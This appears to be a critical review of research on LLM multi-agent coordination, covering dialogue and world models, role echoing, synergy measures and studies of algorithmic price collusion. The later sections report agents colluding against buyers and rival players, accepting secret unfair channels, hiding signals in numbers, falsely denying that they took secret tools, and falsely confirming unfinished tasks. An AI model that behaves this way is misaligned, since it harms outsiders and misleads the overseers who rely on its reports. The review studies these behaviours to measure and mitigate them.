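In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) asked whether talking gives two agents the same picture of their surroundings. The agents controlled a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated house, with tasks such as putting a toy pineapple on a kitchen shelf. They started in different rooms, and each had a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch things on.

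If V₀ and V₁ are the sets of things that the two agents have seen, their observation convergence is

|V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

The score is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number at least one has seen. If one agent has seen a table, a lamp and an apple, and the other a table, an apple and a book, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Belief convergence uses the same formula, but each agent's set also includes whatever its partner has mentioned.

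The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In some runs, agents had to give up a physical action to send a message. A conflict is a step at which both agents choose the same action on the same target.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Steps in conflict | Observation convergence | Belief convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages with a cost | 52.9% | 1.5% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
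| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer when they could talk, by 37 and 5 points. The paper reports 80 episodes, but the Sonnet percentages match counts out of 51 (36, 27 and 21), so these results may rest on fewer episodes than reported.

In the silent condition, two copies of one model worked on the same task in the same house. Without influencing each other, they kept choosing the same actions as each other and ended up having seen nearly all the same things. A lower score is not necessarily worse, since agents that divide up the search should see different rooms.

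Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the failures to what the agents said. They found that neither agent had yet seen 60% to 69% of the things mentioned, which were either invented or anticipated. In the costed condition, only 59 of 511 mentions were of something the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Agents also planned around unseen objects and confirmed to each other that a task was finished when it was not.

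The belief measure has a flaw that affects this explanation. When an agent mentions something neither has seen, the formula adds it to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so each invented object counts as a difference between the two even when both act as if it exists. With such mentions excluded, dialogue raised the overlap by 0.19 in the costed condition, but this version of the measure cannot fall, because true reports can only add to what the agents share. Neither version can detect when two agents share the same false beliefs, which may be the most damaging outcome.

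In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) counted correct and incorrect agreement separately. They added an intervention agent to groups of GPT-4o agents to slow the discussion down with questions. In one task, the group saw cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The right choice is A and 7. Groups were often tempted to turn over the 4, and the intervention agent might ask what that would reveal. In the other task, the group worked out the weights of some blocks.

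The researchers used six methods to train Llama 3 8B as the intervention agent. In the weights task, they measured common ground by the number of statements the group had accepted. DPO, a widely used method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, produced the most common ground (5.7 statements) but also the highest error rate (16.6%). FAAF, which the researchers had designed for this kind of intervention, produced 5.1 statements with an error rate of 7.1%.

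The ranking changed when prompts told the other agents to modify the interventions they received. Groups with the FAAF agent then accepted 8.3 statements with 7.8% errors, while groups using other methods accepted at most 5.8. Nath and colleagues conclude that friction can deepen common ground. This is plausible for agents that resist suggestions, but without the instruction to modify interventions, DPO kept a slight lead even after an adjustment for accuracy (4.9 against 4.6). In the card task, FAAF groups found the right solution most often (49% and 53% of the time in the two conditions) but had no more common ground than several other groups, so how much a group agrees on is a poor guide to whether it is right.

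### Taking on the partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) defines echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and mirrors its partner. For example, an agent playing a hotel customer might start to act as the clerk, rather than just agreeing with the clerk on a room.

Customer agents negotiated with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each side had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule. Combining 22 customer settings with three seller settings gave 66 configurations and over 2,500 conversations. In one conversation, a customer agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash told the hotel agent, "you'll be getting Room 103 for one night at $160", and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel agent confirmed the booking.

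Echoing rates varied between models, from about 5% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the domain, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% for supplies to 58% for cars. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Instructing the customer agent to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing in susceptible models.

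Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of their instructions as a conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the stage of the deal may matter as much as the length. By turn seven or eight, the parties are often confirming terms, which is normally the seller's job. Having agents negotiate for longer before any offer could help distinguish between the two explanations.

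GPT-4o identified the echoing by reading each completed conversation. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but other models flagged echoing more often. On one sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The researchers infer that their rates may be too low, but the published figures for agreement with human reviewers imply a true rate close to GPT-4o's.

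It is less certain that the partner causes the change. Customer agents echoed more often than sellers did, and most chatbots learn in training to offer further assistance. A customer agent may therefore be reverting to the assistant role instead of copying the seller, much as models in long conversations drift towards their own attractor states. Pairing two customer agents would test this, because one that still began to offer rooms could not be copying a seller.

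An agent that slips out of its role does not always harm its own side. In one car sale, the dealer asked $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer accepted. The researchers stress that ordinary success measures miss such failures, because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal.

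The most effective remedy was a structured reply, in which agents had to write a short description of their role in one field and their message in another, and only the message went to the partner. This cut echoing to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The test excluded the Gemini models because they could not combine this format with tools. One of them echoed the most, so comparing the 9% with the overall average of about a third overstates the effect.

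## When convergence helps a group: shared aims and different contributions

Partners need some things in common to follow each other, but a customer agent that starts talking like a hotel clerk has become too much like its partner. The longest record of which kinds of similarity go with good joint work comes from studies of human pairs.

### Repetition and success in human pairs

Reitter and Moore (2007), in *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, tested whether pairs who repeat more do better. They used the Map Task, a collection of 128 recorded dialogues. In each, one person guided a partner along a route, and the partner drew it on a slightly different map of the same imaginary landscape. The area between the original route and the drawn one measures the pair's error.

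Reitter and Moore first trained a program to predict this area from how often words, phrases and grammar rules recurred. Over whole dialogues, repetition and length together accounted for 17% of the variation in success, compared with 9% for length alone. Repetition in the first five minutes accounted for 14%. Grammar seems to have mattered most early on, since leaving it out cut the five-minute figure to 6% but the whole-dialogue figure only to 15%. (Reitter and Moore's discussion has this the other way round, but these are the figures in their table.)

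They then separated quick priming from slower adaptation. To measure priming, they tracked how fast the chance of repeating a grammar rule fell in the 15 seconds after someone used it. Priming clearly occurred, but it was no stronger in successful dialogues (p = 0.91). To measure slower adaptation, they compared the grammar rules used in the two halves of each dialogue, much as Kandra and colleagues later did. Pairs who drew more accurate routes showed more of this slower adaptation (p < 0.05). The link between similarity and success that Pickering and Garrod's account predicts therefore appeared only for similarity that built up over minutes.

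The comparison pooled both speakers, so a person who kept to one way of giving directions would also count as adapting. Nobody told the participants how accurate their routes were, which makes it unlikely that success caused the adaptation. But attentive partners might adapt more and also draw better routes. Adaptation rose again in some of the least successful dialogues, and Reitter and Moore suggest that too much adaptation may be unhelpful. Their later journal article, *Alignment and task success in spoken dialogue* (2014), again found that success was correlated with similar grammar.

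In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Fusaroli and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a perceptual task and agree on an answer. Partners readily adapted to each other's language, but this overall adaptation did not improve their results. Better performance correlated strongly with how much partners matched on vocabulary that was useful for the task. For example, two people who have each glimpsed a picture could benefit from a shared way of saying how sure they are, but would gain little from both starting their sentences with "well".

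The two results differ on general likeness, possibly because the tasks differ. Giving directions takes many similar sentences, whereas a judgement about a picture may depend on a few words. Tian, Griffith and colleagues (2024), who studied school pupils learning computer science together, note that the effects of linguistic alignment depend on the task and the setting.

Partners can also coordinate by doing different things, as when one asks and the other answers. *Investigating conversational dynamics* (2015) compared these complementary patterns with matching in words, intonation and the timing of speech and pauses. The complementary patterns predicted joint performance best, and adding measures of matching did not improve the prediction.

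### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory can express the difference between having the same thing and having things that fit together. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows X. If Y is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when X reliably reports that toss and 0 when X reports some other toss.

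If two agents both know the result of the toss, either can give the answer and asking the second adds nothing, so their information is redundant. Suppose instead that each agent knows the result of a different toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. The answer is then the exclusive-or of two bits. Either result alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty and so gives no information about it, but both together determine it, providing 1 bit of information called synergy.

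| What the answer is | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toss that both agents know | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether their two tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Whether both tosses came up heads | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |

The third case mixes the two. An agent whose toss came up tails knows that the answer is no, while one that got heads is still unsure. Partial information decomposition is a method for dividing such a total into four parts:

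I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The information one agent has alone is the redundancy plus its own unique information. This gives three known quantities and four unknown ones, so researchers must add a rule. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-agent figures. Under this rule, the third case has 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy, and neither agent has unique information.

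The amount of synergy depends on the rule used to define it, so a figure means little unless the researchers name their rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through the same case with a different rule. They define synergy as the most anyone could learn about the answer from a message that reveals neither toss, such as one stating whether the tosses differ. Under this rule, synergy is 0.31 bits.

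Redundant information survives if one agent drops out, while synergy is lost. But when all the members of a group know the same thing, the extra members serve only as backups. Debating copies of one model are close to that case, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Ten agents and a hidden total

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these measures to a guessing game that groups of people can solve. Each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot send messages, and they don't know the other guesses or the size of the group.

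Suppose the target is 173 and each of the ten agents guesses the midpoint of the range still open. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then all guess 12, which is too low, followed by 18, 15, 16 and 17. The group is now stuck, because the total is 170 if everyone guesses 17 and 180 if everyone guesses 18. They can reach 173 if three agents guess 18 and the other seven guess 17. All ten have to use the feedback to get close to the target, and then some have to guess differently from the rest.

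The agents ran on GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version). In a first set of 7,150 groups, each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%. A higher temperature raised them, probably because randomness stops identical agents from moving in step. Riedl then ran 200 groups of ten under each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the rules, with advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range and follow the feedback.
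- **Persona:** the same text, preceded by a description of a person with a name, a job and a personality.
- **ToM** (for theory of mind, or reasoning about what others think): a persona and the same advice, with an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement the group.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl's claims about the prompts therefore concern how the groups behaved.

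For the analysis, he subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess (17.3 if the target is 173) and sorted the results into high and low. He calculated three main quantities. Pairwise synergy is what two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about the pair's next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone. The whole-group score compares the total with the individual guesses as a predictor of the next total:

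score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the gap between the total and the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess. The third quantity is how much the guesses of any three agents reveal about the next total.

Any of these can come out positive by accident, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. One test reassigned each round's guesses among the agents at random. The totals stay the same, but no agent keeps its own habits, so a score that depends on stable roles should fall. The other test cut each run into short blocks of rounds and put the blocks in random order. Each round's guesses stay together, but the longer sequence is lost, so a score that depends on agents adapting from round to round should fall. (This follows the paper's appendix. The main text describes the second test as keeping each agent's own sequence and disrupting the timing between agents.)

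| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group score above the shuffled baseline | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next total | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |

On the first two measures, the ToM groups had the weakest evidence of synergy. They were the only groups in which a few agents' guesses predicted where the total would go next. Three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, and Riedl describes the ToM groups' state as stable but informationally redundant. The ToM prompt seems mainly to have given the agents a shared direction.

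The whole-group result depends on pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of them passed the test individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. With time trends removed, the median score was 0.07 bits above the baseline.

Shared feedback can also produce a positive whole-group score without any division of roles. Suppose three agents each guess high or low by tossing a coin, the total is high if at least two guess high, and everyone then follows the feedback. The next total is always the opposite of the current one, so the current total gives 1 bit of information about it. A single guess matches the majority three quarters of the time, so it gives 0.19 bits, or 0.57 when added up over all three agents. The score is the difference, 0.43 bits, even though the agents only followed the feedback. Shuffling blocks does not fully correct for this, because it also breaks many of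 the links between one round's feedback and the next guesses.

Riedl therefore added a baseline of simple agents that search by midpoints and ignore one another. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. When he sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed straight-line time trends, Plain and Persona groups showed pairwise synergy and ToM groups did not (p = 0.991). When he removed what the simple agents would have done, only the ToM groups showed it (p = 0.025). He prefers the second comparison because it isolates what agents do beyond following feedback. That is a good reason, but a finding that depends on this choice needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

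### Different habits and a common direction

Riedl also tested whether agents in a group differed in lasting habits, such as always guessing a little low, or in how quickly they changed their guesses. More GPT-4.1 groups showed such differences with personas than without, and more still with the ToM prompt. Riedl found no detectable link between a group's success and either the presence of a particular persona or the variety of personas, so personas may work simply by making identical copies of the model behave differently.

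He repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt.

| Model | Success: Plain | Success: Persona | Success: ToM | Groups with differing agents: Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

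Differences between agents are not enough on their own for a group to succeed. Llama 3.1 8B agents differed in most groups, yet those groups nearly always failed, usually by swinging between too high and too low. Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3. Adding the ToM instruction to a persona did not clearly help any of the four models, and Qwen3's success rate fell by 13 points.

Qwen3's reasoning explains some of its difficulty. An agent might work out that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions repeatedly because no whole number lies between them. Many of its agents recognised that the others might have changed their guesses, but could not decide how to respond. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated more than once. Because this instruction makes some agents keep their guesses while others change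 theirs, Qwen3's results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

Riedl told the ToM agents to complement the group, so their complementary guesses may show that they followed an instruction rather than that roles emerged. Every ToM agent also had a persona, so the experiment cannot show what the ToM instruction does without one.

### Synergy, redundancy and success

These measures are hard to relate to success because a run ends when the group hits the target. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the remaining groups to compensate for the missing ones.

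Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). e^0.24 is about 1.27, so each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by 1.27. This fits the example with a target of 173, where agents need to move together and then divide the last few points. The result is a correlation, because Riedl assigned prompts at random but could not assign levels of synergy.

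A mediation analysis estimated how much the ToM prompt changed success through its effect on synergy. The estimate was a gain of 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7 points (p = 0.053). A gain that small would not show up in a direct comparison of 200 groups per prompt, so the equal success rates neither support nor contradict it. The estimate also assumes that nothing else influenced both synergy and success. The interaction is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a new experiment, but the causal claim remains unproven.

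Short runs make all of these estimates less reliable. If guesses are sorted into two levels, a pair of agents has four possible states in each round, which makes 16 possible combinations across two consecutive rounds. Ten rounds contain only nine transitions, so at least seven combinations never occur, even if the agents choose at random. These gaps look like a pattern in the data, so a simple estimate of the information is too high. With three levels, there are 81 combinations, and at least 72 never occur.

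Riedl used several corrections, including one that adds half a count to every combination. In a ten-round run, this adds eight imaginary transitions to the nine real ones. His results for success held under more than one correction, but no correction can recover patterns that a run was too short to contain. Runs that continued for a fixed number of rounds, with a new target after each success, would provide more data and prevent early endings.

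### Agents that can talk

The game was hard because the agents could not send messages. A single agent that controlled the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. Riedl chose the game to isolate coordination between agents that have to act separately, and does not claim that ten agents do better than one. The results show that copies of one model can develop different habits through prompts and shared feedback. The experiment did not test shared wording, because the agents never read each other's words.

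Messages would also change the quantities themselves. In the exclusive-or example, each agent starts with one toss and the pair has 1 bit of synergy. Once the first agent reports its toss, the second can answer alone, so the bit is unique to the second agent. Once the second replies, both know the answer, and the bit that began as synergy is redundant. The same change happened when Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents, which each had half of a problem, read each other's numbers from a shared store.

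A high redundancy score at the end of a conversation could mean that the agents pooled different knowledge, or that they had nothing different to contribute. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure what each agent knew before the first message and what it did afterwards. They would also need to reduce each message to a few categories, since free text has too many possible states for a decomposition.

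Riedl and Rosas argue that such measures are worth the effort, and propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. A team that beats a single agent may just have had more attempts, so a higher score cannot show whether its members combined their contributions. With the terms redundancy and synergy, researchers can at least name the rival explanations separately, and the proposed criterion makes claims of emergence refutable.

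They acknowledge that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so an analysis of ten agents has to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores. A negative whole-group score is inconclusive because the formula can subtract the same redundant information once for every agent. They ask researchers to report their choice of parts, outcome, time step, redundancy rule and shuffled baseline, and to try at least one alternative for several of these. Riedl's reversed result supports this advice.

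The multi-agent evidence in the paper comes from Riedl's own experiment, so it is not independent support. Riedl and Rosas say the experiment shows that performance improves only when redundancy and synergy are both present. That claim is too strong to rest on one interaction in one regression, and they omit the finding that success did not differ between prompts.

### Whose interest the coordination serves

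Mutual information stays the same if success and failure are swapped, so a group that always hits its target and a group that always misses are equally predictable. In Riedl's game, a group that swings between 170 and 180 forever has a highly predictable total but never reaches 173. The ToM groups' guesses carried more information about the next total than other groups' guesses did, but the ToM groups did not succeed more often.

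The measures also depend on an outcome that the researcher chooses. Riedl and Rosas state that the theory does not supply it. If two agents each know half of a safe's password, their synergy about whether it will open is the same when they work for a thief as when they work for the owner. An observer who measures only information about the assigned task could also miss agents coordinating on something else.

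If an observer chose an outsider's losses as the outcome, they would learn that the agents' joint behaviour is related to those losses. But the figure would be the same whether the agents were causing the losses or preventing them. To find out who benefits, the observer needs the payoffs of everyone affected and a standard to compare them with, such as regret, the gap between the reward obtained and the best reward available.

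## Collusion in markets and games, where a competitive baseline exists

In a simulated market or a game with fixed rules, researchers know everyone's payoffs and can work out what agents would earn by acting separately. They can therefore see who gains and who loses from coordination. Harmless and harmful coordination may look the same, because in both cases agents exchange a few words and then all make the choice that is best for them as a group.

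Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested whether messages help agents cooperate in a stag hunt, in which four agents each chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone chose the hare, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3 points each. The agents ran on four open models from 2024. They never cooperated without messages, but did so 48.3% of the time when each could first broadcast a single word. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported 96.7%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

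The earlier version also reports a public goods game with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview. The rules were much like those of Großmann and colleagues' game, except that agents had 20 tokens per round, the multiplier was 4, and agents could pay to punish each other. With messages, cooperation rose from 0% to 100% and the average payoff rose from 192 to 480. Großmann and colleagues' stories had raised contributions without any messages, and in a harder game. This game was easier because, in a group of four, each token an agent contributed returned one token to it, so agents lost nothing by contributing. The messages may have helped agents settle on a choice more than they helped them resist the temptation to keep their tokens.

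The extra tokens came from the multiplier, so nobody outside the group lost anything. Suppose instead that the four agents are sellers who use their one word to agree on a high price. All four earn more if they keep to it, but each could earn even more by undercutting the others. The sellers are again playing a public goods game, but their extra income comes from buyers.

### The profit index and punishment

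Pricing research measures how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly with a profit index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If two sellers would together earn 100 in competition and 150 as a monopoly, and they earn 140, the index is 40/50, or 0.8. The index is 0 at the competitive profit, 1 at the monopoly profit, and negative when the sellers earn less than they would in competition.

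The competitive baseline is usually the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, the prices at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly baseline is the highest profit that one owner of both firms could make.

Several experiments use a market from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

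q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The last 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, calculated a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. By the formula, each firm earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. The monopoly price is 31% higher, and customers buy 23% fewer units at that price.

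Agents can score high on the index without colluding. Two agents that had never tried a lower price could both charge 1.925 by accident and score 1. Either could then raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66, which would reduce the other's profit to 20.0.

Economists therefore also look for punishment of firms that cut their prices. If the second firm responds with a price war that brings both down to the competitive price, the first earns 22.3 per period instead of 33.7. One such period more than cancels the 7.5 it gained by cutting its price, so a firm that expects a price war has a reason to keep its price high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues, which learned by trial and error (Q-learning), learned to punish price cuts, and that the punishment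 faded over several periods.

### Pricing agents without messages

Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents (June 2023 version) set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, as well as the plans it had written in the previous period. The agents did not know the demand formula and could not send messages.

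The researchers compared two prompts, both of which told agents to maximise long-run profit. One ended by telling them not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales.

In 21 runs per prompt, average prices and profits over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both prompts. The first prompt led to much higher prices than the second (p < 0.00001) and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that undercutting increases sales, so the second prompt probably changed what agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

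Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, a small change compared with the monopoly markup of 0.925. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but this cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions, so the content of the plans did influence prices.

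The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. In a regression on runs with the first prompt, an agent's price depended on its own price in the previous period (coefficient 0.484) and on its competitor's price in that period (0.103). If the competitor cut its price by 0.10, the agent would cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period. With the second prompt, the agent would cut its price by only 0.002.

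These responses are in the right direction, but they look too small to deter price cuts. According to the regression, if one firm permanently cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66, its competitor would eventually drop to about 1.87. The firm that made the cut would still earn 39 per period, up from 33.7. Agents may react more harshly to a large cut than to the ordinary price changes in the data. A direct test would force one agent to make such a cut and record how the other responded.

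Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, also from 2025, and found a weaker effect. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the average price was above the competitive level only with the first prompt and below it with the second, whereas in the original experiment it was above that level with both. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

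Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Charging agents expected damages that rose with the overcharge brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the largest effect, but it also changed the market, so Garra had to calculate a new competitive baseline.

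### Sellers that can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers communicate in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The sellers in the table ran on GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version).

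| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning that they were monitored | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | $378 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for more than $90, the study's competitive price, and their asking prices converged over time. Another language model found more signs of coordination in their written reasoning. The difference in trade prices is less certain because the intervals overlap.

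The sellers would have made $1,500 in total if every possible lot had traded at $90, but they earned far less in every condition. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that they sold roughly 43 of 150 lots with messages and 79 without. If monopoly means selling every lot at $100, the profit index is about −0.7 with messages and −0.6 without. Talking seems to have led the sellers to attempt collusion without making it profitable.

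The $90 baseline is questionable. There were as many buyers as sellers, and all were willing to trade at any price between $80 and $100, so supply equaled demand at every price in that range. A price of $90 divides the gains equally, but competition alone would not force sellers to accept it.

The effect of pressure is also hard to attribute to collusion. The chief executive told each seller in a message that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins were too low. A seller could respond by holding out for a high price without coordinating with anyone.

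Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to lower their prices to secure a trade. Their average trade prices were $88.63 and $91.44 respectively, again with overlapping intervals.

### An "efficiency" prompt and market division

Firms can also collude by dividing up products or customers. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), two firms run by Google's Gemini decided how much to make of each of two products. This is a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and total supply determines the price. The study used two prompts, one with instructions to outperform the competitor and dominate the market, and the other with instructions to make efficient decisions and balance supply and demand.

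Firms given the efficiency prompt had each taken over one product by the second round, while those given the competitive prompt had only partly specialised by the fifth. Jain and Kiran argue that talk of efficiency makes dividing the market the obvious solution, while competitive language makes each firm less sure of what the other will do. Fish and colleagues similarly found that mentioning undercutting led to lower prices.

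Such a division could raise the prices buyers pay. As a hypothetical example, suppose two firms can each make two products, each product's price is 100 minus the total quantity made, and production is free. If the firms compete in both products, each firm makes 33.3 units of each, and both products sell for 33.3. If each firm makes only one product, it produces 50 units and charges 50. Each firm's profit rises from 2,222 to 2,500, and the profit index rises from 0 to 1.

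Jain and Kiran report no prices, profits or competitive baseline, so nobody can calculate this index for their firms. Specialisation can also benefit buyers if each firm is better at making one of the products. The article describes one ten-round run per prompt, and the prompts differ in many phrases. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not establish that the word "efficiency" causes collusion.

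### An openly unfair private channel

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to acquire a means of colluding. An agent in a four-player game was told that it could have a private channel to one other player, and that the channel was secret and unfair to the rest. It could then accept or refuse. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse.

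One game was Liar's Bar, in which players play cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. The other game was Cleanup, in which players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone keeps a shared river clean. Players can also freeze each other for five steps.

Ten of the 12 models in the main test accepted the channel every time. The table shows results for some of them and for four newer models, which Zeng and Rudzicz tested only in Liar's Bar. The neutral offer still described a private channel for two players but did not mention unfairness.

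| Model | Accepted the unfair offer | Accepted the neutral offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |

Several models refused the channel when it was labeled unfair but accepted it without that label. Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to include the label. However, an agent that accepted had not necessarily decided to cheat, because the offer came from the game's designer and the agent could treat it as part of the rules. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52%, although most of the models that had accepted still did.

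To see how agents used the channel, Zeng and Rudzicz ran games with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They analysed 1,869 private messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar. Agents revealed their cards in 79.6% of the messages, promised not to challenge each other in 73.7%, and chose other players to target in 73.6%. The researchers introduced the channel at game 20 of a 50-game series, which leaves exactly 31 games, so all the messages may come from one series. Other pairs of agents could behave differently.

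The agents mostly kept their promises. With a channel, the partners challenged 30.7% of claims, down from 97.6% without one, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. As their coalition gained an advantage over the other players, scores became less equal. On a scale where 1 means that everyone scores the same, equality fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, the other players' scores almost stopped rising. These comparisons use ordinary play as the baseline because neither game has a simple competitive price.

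Agents did not reliably report whether they had accepted a secret tool. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models about this in 456 follow-up tests, which also covered a tool that gave secret strategic hints. Three of the models gave 72 false denials between them, nearly all when the observer could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool every time in that situation, but it also often denied accepting tools that were open to everyone, so its denials were not specific to collusion.

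### Signals made of numbers

Agents can coordinate through channels that people find hard to read, including by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple case in which agents could send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning. Two copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3 played each other in four types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The study covered 26,880 games, including games with ordinary English messages and games with no messages.

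The researchers measured how evenly agents used the available numbers by dividing the entropy of their messages by the maximum possible entropy. With 1,000 possible numbers, an agent that used all of them equally often would score 1, and one that used only ten of them equally often would score 1/3. All four models favoured a small set of numbers when told to communicate, often repeating values from the game's payoffs.

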